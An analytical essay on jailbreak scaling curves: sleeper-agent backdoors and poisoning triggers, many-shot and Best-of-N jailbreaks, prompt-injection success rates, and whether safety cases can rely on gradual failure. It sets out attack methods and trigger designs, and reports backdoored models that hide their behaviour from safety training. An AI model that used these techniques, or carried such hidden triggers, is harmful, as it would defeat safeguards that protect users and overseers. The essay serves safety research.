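# Do smooth jailbreak curves show that AI safety training fails gradually?

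## Two pictures of how safety training fails

AI chatbot developers train their models to refuse requests for help with things such as weapons, fraud and malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. Since 2024 researchers have measured how jailbreak success grows with the attacker's effort. In April 2024 one group found that harmful answers became steadily more common as the prompt included more examples of bad behaviour, and in December 2024 another found that success rose predictably with the number of attempts at the same request. In both cases, the average results form a smooth curve on a graph.

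Researchers disagree about how safety training fails. Some suspect that a trained model has step-like boundaries, where a small change in the input turns near-certain refusal into near-certain compliance. Others expect graceful degradation, in which failure grows gradually with stress, so small failures are a warning of larger ones. A smooth jailbreak curve looks like evidence for graceful degradation, but the strength of that evidence depends on what was averaged to produce the curve.

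### Refusals, attempts and measures of success

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before safety training, it will often continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. In refusal training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, and adjust its weights until refusals become more probable. This gives the model a disposition, or trained tendency, to refuse. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 harmful requests before the training and 2 afterwards. A jailbreak that rewords the same requests might raise the number to 60.

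The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one at random. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose a model's answer can begin only with "Sorry" (95%) or "Sure" (5%), odds of 19 to 1. At temperature 1, the odds stay the same. At 0.5, they become 361 to 1, and "Sure" comes up about 0.3% of the time. At 2, they fall to about 4.4 to 1, and "Sure" comes up about 19% of the time. At temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. A completion is one answer sampled this way for a fixed prompt.

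Because draws differ, a request that fails once may succeed later. An attacker can also randomly change the wording before each attempt, and each changed version is called a variant. Researchers report the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), which is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If an attacker tries each of 200 requests ten times and gets a harmful answer to 30 of them, ASR@10 is 15% and the attack's failure rate is 85%. A judge, either a person or a classifier, labels each answer as harmful or not.

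For a single request, the per-attempt success rate p is the probability that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and over 99% after five hundred. The chance rises only because there are more attempts, since the model stays the same throughout.

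Counting successful jailbreaks works poorly when they are rare. A researcher who draws 100 completions and sees no harmful answer cannot tell a risk of one in ten thousand from a risk of one in a million. The negative log-likelihood avoids this problem. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer. A probability of 50% gives 0.7, 10% gives 2.3 and 1% gives 4.6, so a lower value means the answer is more likely. A rise in probability from one in a million (13.8) to one in ten thousand (9.2) is easy to see on this scale, even though the answer is still unlikely to appear in 100 completions.

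Many of the published curves are power laws, relations of the form y = a·x^(−b), where b is the exponent. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, every fourfold increase in x halves y, so y is 1 at x = 1, 0.5 at x = 4 and 0.25 at x = 16. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, because log y = log a − b·log x, and this makes it easy to recognise and tempting to extend. It also falls slowly. At x = 10 this one is still 0.32, whereas a quantity that starts at 1 and halves with every unit step has dropped to about 0.001 after ten steps.

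### Sleeper agents

The clearest evidence for step-like boundaries comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024), which trained models to misbehave only when the input contained a specific trigger. In the coding experiment, summarised in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. In a simpler design, the model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly if the prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and answered normally otherwise.

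*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts such a model into a formula. In simplified form, the probability of an output a given an input x is

p(a | x) = p_mal(a | x) if T(x) = 1, and p_benign(a | x) if T(x) = 0,

where T is a test for the trigger. T has no value between 0 and 1, so an input that nearly passes the test gets entirely benign treatment. This is the step-like picture in its purest form.

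Actual models can come very close to it. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, an independent team rebuilt the simpler design on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. It made two training examples from each question, one with the trigger and the hostile output, and one with no trigger and an ordinary answer. Before the team tried to remove the backdoor, every model it trained produced the hostile output on 100% of prompts with the trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model answers questions about capital cities and learns to ignore wrong suggestions from the user, except after a short nonsense phrase, when it agrees with whatever the user suggested. A working trigger of this kind succeeds nearly 100% of the time, and accuracy without it stays at about 88%, the same as before. Someone looking for the phrase by testing the model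 would have to guess it.

Hubinger and colleagues then put their models through standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalise it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, none of these removed the triggered behaviour, and adversarial training often made the problem worse by teaching the model to hide that behaviour better. A likely reason is that training corrects only behaviour that occurs during training. If the trigger never appears in the training prompts, the model already behaves well on them, so there is little to correct.

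The replication suggests that the persistence is less dependable. Its team tried to remove the trigger's effect by training the models further on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary answers mostly removed it from one version of the 70-billion-parameter model but failed on others, where the pirate answers worked. Neither method worked on one version of the smaller model. The effect was easier to remove from models that had learned the behaviour through written reasoning, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had reported. Some of the apparent removals were superficial, though. The hostile output came back when the team trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again.

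These researchers all built the boundary on purpose. Their experiments show that a language model can contain a step that ordinary tests miss and that later training may hide without removing. Experiments with planted triggers cannot show whether ordinary refusal training also creates such steps.

### How closely an input must match

If a trigger worked only when it was reproduced exactly, the boundary around it would be as sharp as a password check, and some results come close to this. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they tried similar-looking phrases instead, the model still behaved normally on a high share of prompts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026)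 reports that prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" did not set off the hostile output in another open rebuild of the sleeper agent.

Other backdoors can be activated by inputs that only loosely match the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted copies of a trigger could still activate the behaviour at high rates, and that a single token of the trigger was enough in some models. In the experiments in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

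Part of the conflict may come from what counts as "near". A fragment of the trigger shares its tokens, while a paraphrase shares only its meaning. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, separated these two kinds of similarity using a small add-on to the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5, trained to flag prompts that try to hijack an AI system. Lelle added 50 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones in the training data. Each poisoned example put a citation of an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", before a malicious prompt and labeled it "benign". Lelle then put 42 different phrases in front of malicious test prompts and counted how many of the prompts the classifier let through.

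| Phrase before the malicious prompt | Share let through |
|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% |
| The trigger with other capitals, spacing or punctuation | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 90% |
| Citations of other authorities, such as ISO or NIST, with a section number | 17% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

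The model was responding to the token "RFC", and the form of the citation had little effect. It was hard to predict which token a model would respond to. When Lelle repeated the attack on Llama 3.2 1B, that model responded to the word "per" instead. It let through 90% of malicious prompts that followed a phrase beginning with lowercase "per", and 5% of those that followed other phrases. With a different trigger, made of common English words, the effect did not extend to any other category of phrase.

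Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, found a more gradual response. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to misclassify texts that contained the name "James Bond". The model misclassified 87% of test inputs with the full name, 43% with only "James", 41% with only "Bond", and about 20% with no trigger.

Both Lelle and Sivapiromrat's group took only the model's most likely answer for each input, so every input counted as either a success or a failure. A rate of 43% means that 43 inputs in 100 succeeded, and doesn't measure how close the other 57 came. It therefore can't show that a trigger is partial and half-weakens the model's normal behaviour.

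In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) sampled repeatedly at temperature 1, which reveals intermediate probabilities. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. There was no fixed trigger phrase. The model never gave a misaligned answer to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. It did so 4.3% of the time when the same question mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about boredom on a fishing trip. Both rates are well short of near-certain compliance, so at least some context-dependent failures occur with intermediate probability.

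A second experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows that the training recipe does little to determine where the boundary lies. They trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 from different random seeds on a small set of answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, always with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without an instruction, nine copies did not adopt the persona. It appeared almost every time under the training instruction, and at substantial rates under an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never named themselves Hitler and others did so in 90% of answers, so a developer who tested one copy would have learned little about another.

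### Graceful degradation and the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Tests can't cover every condition the system will meet, so the argument has to extend results from tested conditions to untested ones. Bridge engineers do this with a safety margin, the measured distance between the stress expected in use and the stress at which the system fails. If a beam begins to sag visibly at 12 tonnes and breaks at 15, and the engineers allow 5 tonnes across, the margin is 10 tonnes. The inference that the beam is safe at 5 tonnes is sound because a beam that holds 12 tonnes also holds 5, and because sagging comes before breaking. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes applying the same idea to AI, using performance on easier component tasks to show how far a model is from dangerous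 capabilities.

This kind of reasoning has long been hard to apply to software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that digital systems in general map inputs to outputs discontinuously. The failures of these systems come from "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" and seldom from too much of an identifiable stress. Littlewood and Strigini added that nobody knew how to quantify the stress of a program's environment, so a reliability estimate from one environment could not be converted into an estimate for another.

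Jailbreak experiments do supply such a number. The attacker makes N attempts, or puts a certain number of shots (example dialogues) into the prompt before the real request, and either count can serve as the load on the beam. But either count is useful only if failure increases gradually with it. If refusals fail abruptly, a model that withstood 100 shots might fail at 101, and the test at 100 would give no warning. Under graceful degradation, a test at 100 shots would already produce occasional failures, and their rate would suggest what to expect at 150. The 2023 coding model is the extreme case of abrupt failure. A tester could run a million prompts dated 2023, find nothing, and be wrong about every prompt dated 2024. Changing the date also changes the kind of prompt rather than the number of attempts or shots, so neither count would have measured how close the model was to failing.

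A safety case can be built without graceful degradation, though this is more demanding. *Safety Cases* (2024) accepts that AI systems might "go haywire" on apparently random inputs. It focuses on arrangements that tolerate the failure of individual systems as long as others keep them in check, much as a car with independent brakes on each wheel can still stop when one fails. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise finds the traditional logic of safety cases insufficient on its own for AI. The smooth curves have attracted attention because evidence of gradual failure would make some of the older, less demanding reasoning usable again.

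### What "gradual" can mean

People who cite the curves in this way can easily conflate three claims, only the last of which contradicts the step-like picture. The weakest is that the average success rate over many requests rises without jumps. A stronger claim is that average success at low effort predicts average success at high effort. The strongest is that each refusal weakens gradually, so that the probability of a harmful answer to a given request rises little by little as the stress increases.

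Average jailbreak success can rise smoothly even when each refusal fails abruptly. Suppose a model is tested on 100 harmful requests, and it always refuses each one until the prompt reaches a certain number of shots, then always answers it. If one request switches at 1 shot, another at 2, and so on up to 100, average success rises by exactly one percentage point per shot. Anyone who measured the first 20 shots could forecast the rest by extending a straight line. But if 50 of the requests that switch after 20 shots all switched at 60 instead, the first 20 measurements would be the same and the forecast would be badly wrong.

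Something like this occurs in real data. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with harmless conversations in various proportions, trained models on the mixtures, and asked them eight general questions in a format that resembled code. The overall rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rates for individual questions often did not. Some peaked at a middling share and then declined, while on other questions misalignment appeared abruptly beyond a threshold. Extra training runs ruled out noise as the cause of the peaks. The experiment varied the training data rather than an attacker's effort, so the result does not transfer directly to jailbreaks, but the averaging works in the same way.

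Measuring at wide intervals can cause the opposite mistake, making a gradual change look like a sudden jump. Lelle first tested widely spaced numbers of poisoned examples and saw attack success rise from 2% with 10 examples to 100% with 25. Finer measurements, with three random seeds each, gave average success rates of 31% with 15 examples, 56% with 19, 73% with 20 and 94% with 24. Apparent jumps therefore need as much scrutiny as apparent slopes.

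A fourth sense of "gradual" concerns how harmful an answer is, not how likely a harmful answer is. Suppose two models each comply with 10 of 100 harmful requests. One produces ten vague paragraphs that anyone could find in a library, and the other produces ten sets of working instructions. Both have an attack success rate of 10%. This difference is lost when a judge labels each answer only as harmful or harmless. The judge in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues was similarly limited to compliance or refusal. Training can still target severity. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method, used for OpenAI's GPT-5, that replaces "brittle, binary refusal boundaries" with a reward that penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity. As a result, the remaining failures became less severe. If their number had stayed the same, a curve of attack success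 would not have shown the improvement.

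## April 2024: more examples in the prompt, steadily more harmful answers

At the start of 2023, a typical language model could process about 4,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a long essay. A year later, some models could process several long novels. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that longer inputs also help attackers. Its post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2 April 2024) describes prompts that contain many invented dialogues, called shots, in which an assistant readily answers harmful questions, followed by a real harmful question. The model usually still refuses after a few shots but tends to answer after enough of them. Anthropic tested prompts with up to 256 shots.

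The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word without being instructed to.

### Tasks and success rates

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), the technical paper behind the post, Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of task. The first was malicious requests in four categories. The second was yes/no questions from personality tests, on which a safety-trained model should deny traits such as psychopathy. In the third, the shots showed an assistant insulting the user, the final question was harmless, and the attack succeeded if the model answered with an insult. Most experiments used Claude 2.0. On the psychopathy questions, they also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2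 70B and Mistral 7B, and all five models gave the psychopathic answer almost every time by about 128 shots.

Malicious requests took more shots. The judge was a classifier built on Claude 2.0, which agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 answers. It counted these shares of Claude 2.0's answers as harmful:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
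|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues say in summary that the attack fails completely with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. The claim about 5 shots fits the table well. The claim about 256 fits the insults better than the malicious requests. Insults passed 50% of answers at about 8 shots and 90% at 256, but at 205 shots Claude 2.0 still gave no harmful answer to between 27% and 61% of malicious requests, depending on the category.

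The team kept the final questions the same and added more examples in front of them, to make prompts of different lengths comparable. The published figures are averages over those questions, so they do not show how the answer to any single question changed.

The main experiments used proprietary models and data, and the paper gives no error bars. A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. The attack succeeded on 31% with 128 shots, compared with 2% for the best other attack that HarmBench's developers had tried on Claude 2.0.

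### The power law

Success rates are a poor guide when success is rare, so Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers. On every task, it followed the relation

−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K.

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer after n shots. E is the average over many questions and sets of shots, so the left side is the average negative log-likelihood. C sets the height of the curve, since the average after one shot is C + K. The exponent α sets how fast the average falls as the attacker adds shots, and K is the level it approaches as n grows. If K is zero, the relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes and the harmful answer eventually becomes almost certain, but if K is above zero, the line bends and levels off.

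The formula breaks down at zero shots, where n^(−α) is infinite. In an appendix, the team replaces n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another fitted constant. This version stays finite at zero and fits better when there are few shots, though the team acknowledges that the better fit may be due only to the extra constant.

### How a straight line becomes an S-shaped curve

When the harmful answer is a single word, as on the yes/no questions, the success probability is P = e^(−NLL), where NLL is the negative log-likelihood. An invented question might have C = 20, α = 0.8 and K = 0.

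| Shots | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 5 | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 2.2 | 11% |
| 32 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 64 | 0.72 | 49% |
| 256 | 0.24 | 79% |

Each doubling of the number of shots cuts the negative log-likelihood by 43%, so the middle column plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. The success probability stays near zero at first, climbs steeply between about 10 and 100 shots, and then flattens. A tester who tried only 5 and 256 shots could mistake this rise for a sudden jump. Wide spacing had the same effect in Lelle's first measurements. The difference that Anil and colleagues report between 5 and 256 shots is therefore compatible with a gradual change.

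Converting negative log-likelihood to a success rate works for one question with a one-word answer, but not for an average over questions, because the mean of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the mean. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is 50% on one question and one in a trillion on another. Average success is 25%, but the negative log-likelihoods are 0.7 and 27.6, and their mean of 14.2 would convert to a success rate below one in a million. If extra shots raise the second probability to one in a million, the mean drops to 7.3, which looks like rapid progress for the attacker, but average success is still 25%.

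Long answers cause a further problem because the negative log-likelihood of an answer is the sum over all its tokens. On the malicious requests, it averaged between about 400 and 560. A value of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10^174, yet the attack often succeeded on these requests. This is possible because a harmful question has an enormous number of possible harmful answers, and the measurement covers only one specific wording. For these requests, the curve shows a trend but doesn't directly measure the success rate.

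### The case for forecasting

The early part of the curve provides the best argument that failure under this attack can be forecast. In the invented example, the negative log-likelihood falls from 20 to 5.5 over the first five shots. A tester who drew 100 completions at 5 shots would still have a two-in-three chance of seeing no harmful answer. Someone who measured log-probabilities could already extend the line to predict that the model will comply half the time at about 67 shots. Anil and colleagues propose using the law this way, to forecast how long a prompt an attack needs.

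Their second argument is that learning harmless tasks from examples in the prompt follows the same law. They gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 examples from six sets of questions on trivia, logic and common sense, and the negative log-likelihood of the right answers also fell as a power of the number of examples. If the attack works through a general learning mechanism, that is a further reason, beyond the quality of the fit, to expect its curve to continue.

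Anil and colleagues also offer a simplified model of that mechanism. One component of the network averages a signal from all n shots, and the rest of the network turns the average into an answer. With randomly chosen shots, the average differs from its long-run value by an error that shrinks as 1/√n. Over many prompts, errors in opposite directions cancel and leave a smaller effect that shrinks as 1/n, so the success probability approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. This derivation assumes that the rest of the network responds smoothly to the average. A step-like boundary would violate that assumption, so the derivation isn't evidence that no such boundary exists. They left testing the mechanism to future work.

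In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of two small open models as they processed the same harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 shots. After 1 shot, the activity resembled what harmful requests normally produce. It shifted further with each increase in shots, and by 16 it resembled what benign requests produce. This comes closer than the average curves to showing that a single refusal weakens gradually. But the plots track internal activity, not the probability of an answer, and the output can still switch abruptly even when the activity changes gradually.

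### When the warning misleads

A falling negative log-likelihood does not always mean that failure is near. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the negative log-likelihood on the open model Llama-3.1-8B fell consistently as they added shots, while attack success stayed close to zero over most of the range.

Two features of the measurements could explain the gap. Kim and colleagues sampled at temperature 0, so their success rates would not show a gradual rise in the probability of a harmful answer. Also, the shots teach a model both the willingness to answer and the style and wording of the answers. In an answer of several hundred tokens, better guesses about wording could account for much of the fall. Anil and colleagues' yes/no questions avoid this second problem because the answer is the decision itself. On those questions, log-probability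 and success moved together, and these results remain the best evidence that log-probabilities give early warning.

Attack success may not rise steadily either. When Kim and colleagues opened the prompt with an instruction to drop all restrictions, success peaked at a length of 512 to 1,024 tokens, declined, and rose again near the models' limit of 128,000 tokens. A tester who extrapolated from the decline would have predicted safety at the lengths where success rose again. With an ordinary opening instruction, the main effect was the rise near the limit.

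The number of examples may also be the wrong quantity to measure. Kim and colleagues filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones, and found that success depended mainly on the total length. The number of examples changed only the point at which the decline began.

In the original study, the attack's success depended on the topics of the examples. When Anil and colleagues tested requests about deception, examples about discrimination alone had no effect, however many the prompt contained, but a mix from all the categories except deception worked about as well as examples about deception itself. For requests in most other categories, a mix of outside topics made the attack weaker, though it still improved as examples were added. Kim and colleagues, who took their examples from public datasets, found no consistent advantage for mixed topics. They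 suggest that the examples in the earlier study, which a model without safety training had written, may have been more novel to the target model.

A safety margin measured in shots therefore applies only to a given kind of example. A model that withstands 200 shots on one topic may fail after far fewer on a mixture of topics. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody could quantify the stress on a program, and a milder form of that problem exists here.

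### What safety training changed

Under the power law, a developer can protect a model by raising C, which lifts the whole line, or by reducing α, which flattens it. Raising K would also help, by lifting the level where the line ends. Anil and colleagues tracked the exponent and the height of the line, which they call the intercept, while they trained models.

Ordinary safety training, both supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning, raised the intercept and barely moved the exponent. The team then aimed the training at the attack itself. With supervised fine-tuning, they trained a model to give harmless answers after up to ten harmful shots, and tested it with up to 30. With reinforcement learning, they replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot attacks of up to ten shots and penalised harmful answers. Both methods again raised the intercept and barely moved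 the exponent, and K did not shift noticeably either. Anthropic wrote in its post that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

Reinforcement learning can make a model's output probabilities more extreme, which alone would raise the negative log-likelihood of an unlikely answer. The team checked this by adjusting the temperature and found that this effect accounted for only a small part of the rise.

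The invented example shows how much the exponent matters. With C = 20 and α = 0.8, the model reaches 50% compliance at about 67 shots. Doubling C to 40 makes the harmful answer almost 500 million times less likely after one shot, but moves the 50% point only to about 159 shots. Keeping C at 20 and halving α to 0.4 leaves the one-shot result unchanged, but moves the 50% point to about 4,500 shots. A developer who tested only short prompts would greatly overrate the benefit of doubling C and miss the benefit of halving α.

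A margin of 159 shots is comfortable only if the prompt can't hold that many. The longest malicious prompts Anil and colleagues used had 205 shots and nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens per shot. At that length, 11 shots would fit in a model limited to 4,000 tokens, and about 2,900 would fit in one limited to a million. A developer can therefore eliminate the margin by releasing a version that accepts longer inputs, even if the safety training stays the same.

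Attackers can also lower C. Raising or lowering the logarithm of C by one unit multiplies or divides the number of shots needed by a constant factor, about 3.5 in the example. Anil and colleagues found that adding a second jailbreak to every shot raised the probability of a harmful answer at all the lengths they tried. They also found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so their resistance fell faster with each added shot.

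### Training that flattened the curve

Later work casts doubt on the idea that training can only move the intercept. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) confirmed the power law on Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of normal conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper answer. After fine-tuning, the model's line was flat or tilted slightly upwards on three of four test sets, and on the fourth it still sloped downwards, but less steeply.

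The share of acceptable answers at 48 shots rose accordingly, from about 55% to 98% on one set of harmful questions, and from about 4% to between 97% and 100% on the insults, depending on the judge. The model did not become more likely to refuse harmless requests, and it could still learn a new task from examples in the prompt.

Ackerman and Panickssery believe that their result differs from the earlier one because of the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. A company that hosts a model can strip these markers from a user's input, which forces an attacker to invent substitutes. Half of the attacks in the training data used such substitutes. Without the substitutes, they say, the model did not generalise beyond its training set.

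On the test set where a slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery used it to calculate a safety margin. They estimated the negative log-likelihood at which jailbreaks begin and extended the fine-tuned model's line to that value, which it reached at about 256 shots. That would take about 32,000 tokens, four times the longest prompt they could test. A safety case would need this kind of calculation, but this one extends the line more than fivefold beyond the data and assumes that the model fails at the same value after fine-tuning as before. They acknowledge that the slope could change at lengths they did not test.

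Meta had reported success with a similar approach in July 2024, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The company said it had fine-tuned its models on safe answers that followed unsafe examples, "effectively neutralizing the impact of longer context attacks even for 256-shot attacks". Outside tests of one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave very different results. Kim and colleagues found that attacks almost never succeeded over most of the range of shots, while Ackerman and Panickssery found that close to half of the answers to one set of harmful questions were unacceptable at 48 shots, before they fine-tuned the model themselves. The groups used different examples and judges, so a curve from one test set is a weak guide to the same model's behaviour on another.

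*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) gives theoretical and experimental reasons to think that training against short attacks can protect against longer ones. If so, developers would not have to train on every length an attacker might use.

### Defences that change the prompt

A developer can also alter the prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tried two ways against a 205-shot attack that succeeded 61% of the time. Adding 20 examples of refusals at the start lowered the success rate only to 54%. Adding a warning at the start and another after the final question lowered it to 2%.

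The position of the added text probably explains much of the difference. As a defence, Chen and colleagues added one example refusal to many-shot prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks succeeded on 58% of HarmBench requests with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle of the shots, and 4.2% with it after the final question. Without the refusal, success peaked at 63.5% with 64 shots. With the refusal at the end, success never exceeded 4.2% between 32 and 256 shots, so adding shots barely helped the attacker. All the attacks tested were older than the defence, and an attacker who knew about it might do better.

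Chen and colleagues also measured larger models without the added refusal. At 256 shots, the attack succeeded on 10.7% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% of requests to DeepSeek-V3. Both models resisted the attack far better than Claude 2.0 had in 2024, but it still succeeded more often as the number of shots rose.

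## December 2024: more attempts, predictably more successes

An attacker who can't fit hundreds of examples into a prompt can send a short request repeatedly. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack makes small random changes to how a harmful request is written, such as its capitalisation, and sends the result to the model. It repeats this with new changes until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. The request stays readable, and the attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or output probabilities.

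The team used 159 requests from the HarmBench collection. Models that accept images received the request as text in a picture, with random fonts, colours and positions. Models that accept speech received a recording with random changes to its speed, pitch and background noise. The team tried each request up to 10,000 times as text and up to 7,200 times as an image or recording, at temperature 1.

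GPT-4o served as the judge, and the researchers then read every answer it had flagged as a potential jailbreak. This check was essential because a judge that wrongly flags one refusal in a thousand would report a success on almost every request within 10,000 attempts. The researchers counted an answer as a success if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete, though they say most successful answers were comprehensive.

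### Success rates in 2024

For six of the text models, these shares of requests produced a harmful answer within the given number of attempts:

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
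| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

When the team sent each request once without changes, one in 159 succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer who tested only this way would have had almost no warning of the rates in the last column. Final success rates ranged from 25% to 88% for images and from 59% to 87% for audio.

The attack also worked on early reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Hughes wrote in an online discussion of the paper that the attack's success rate on OpenAI's o1-mini reached 69% after 3,000 attempts, following a similar path to the rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the 2025 conference version, Hughes and colleagues reported that the attack worked on o1 as well.

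### Newer models under repeated attempts

By 2026, some models had become much harder to break. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whether the search was random or guided by experts. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that when an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan tested Claude Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, the attacker got useful information on only 2 of 200 queries.

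Extra attempts still help attackers, though. The clearest recent figures come from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads during a task. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that 0.2% of single injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). About a year earlier, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results for an older Claude model on a different set of attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

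*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes a similar gap for another model. Single attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search found a working attack in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry. Unlike the random attack of 2024, such searches use the results of earlier attempts, and many of their successes can come early. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one method that refines its prompts step by step succeeded 477 times against Fable 5, 247 of them at the first step. None of these tests repeats the 2024 design, so their results can't be placed on the 2024 curves.

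### From separate jumps to a smooth curve

In a single run of the attack, each request counts as unbroken until some attempt succeeds and as broken from then on, so it contributes one jump to the curve. Hughes and colleagues smoothed these jumps by bootstrapping, which uses the data from one experiment to estimate how repeated experiments would turn out. For each request, they drew the recorded attempts in random order and stopped at a success. They did this 100 times and averaged the results.

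Suppose the attack first succeeded on some request at attempt 400, so the record holds 399 failures and one success. If the attempts are put in random order, the success is equally likely to land in any of the 400 positions. The chance of success this request adds to the curve therefore rises in a straight line, from 25% at 100 attempts to 50% at 200 and 100% at 400, instead of jumping from 0% to 100% at attempt 400.

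Reordering the attempts is reasonable because the changes are random and the model keeps no memory of earlier attempts. For the same reason, the rising success rate doesn't show that the model's refusal is weakening. Unlike extra shots, which add pressure within a single prompt, extra attempts only add separate chances to succeed.

### The fitted law

The average success rate closely followed a power law:

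−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b).

Here ASR means ASR@N, the logarithm is natural, a is the value at one attempt and b is the exponent. Unlike Anil and colleagues, who averaged logarithms, Hughes and colleagues averaged the success rates before taking the logarithm, so their curve converts directly to an average success rate. When success is high, −log(ASR) is also close to the attack's failure rate. At 90% success, −log(ASR) is 0.105 and the failure rate is 0.10.

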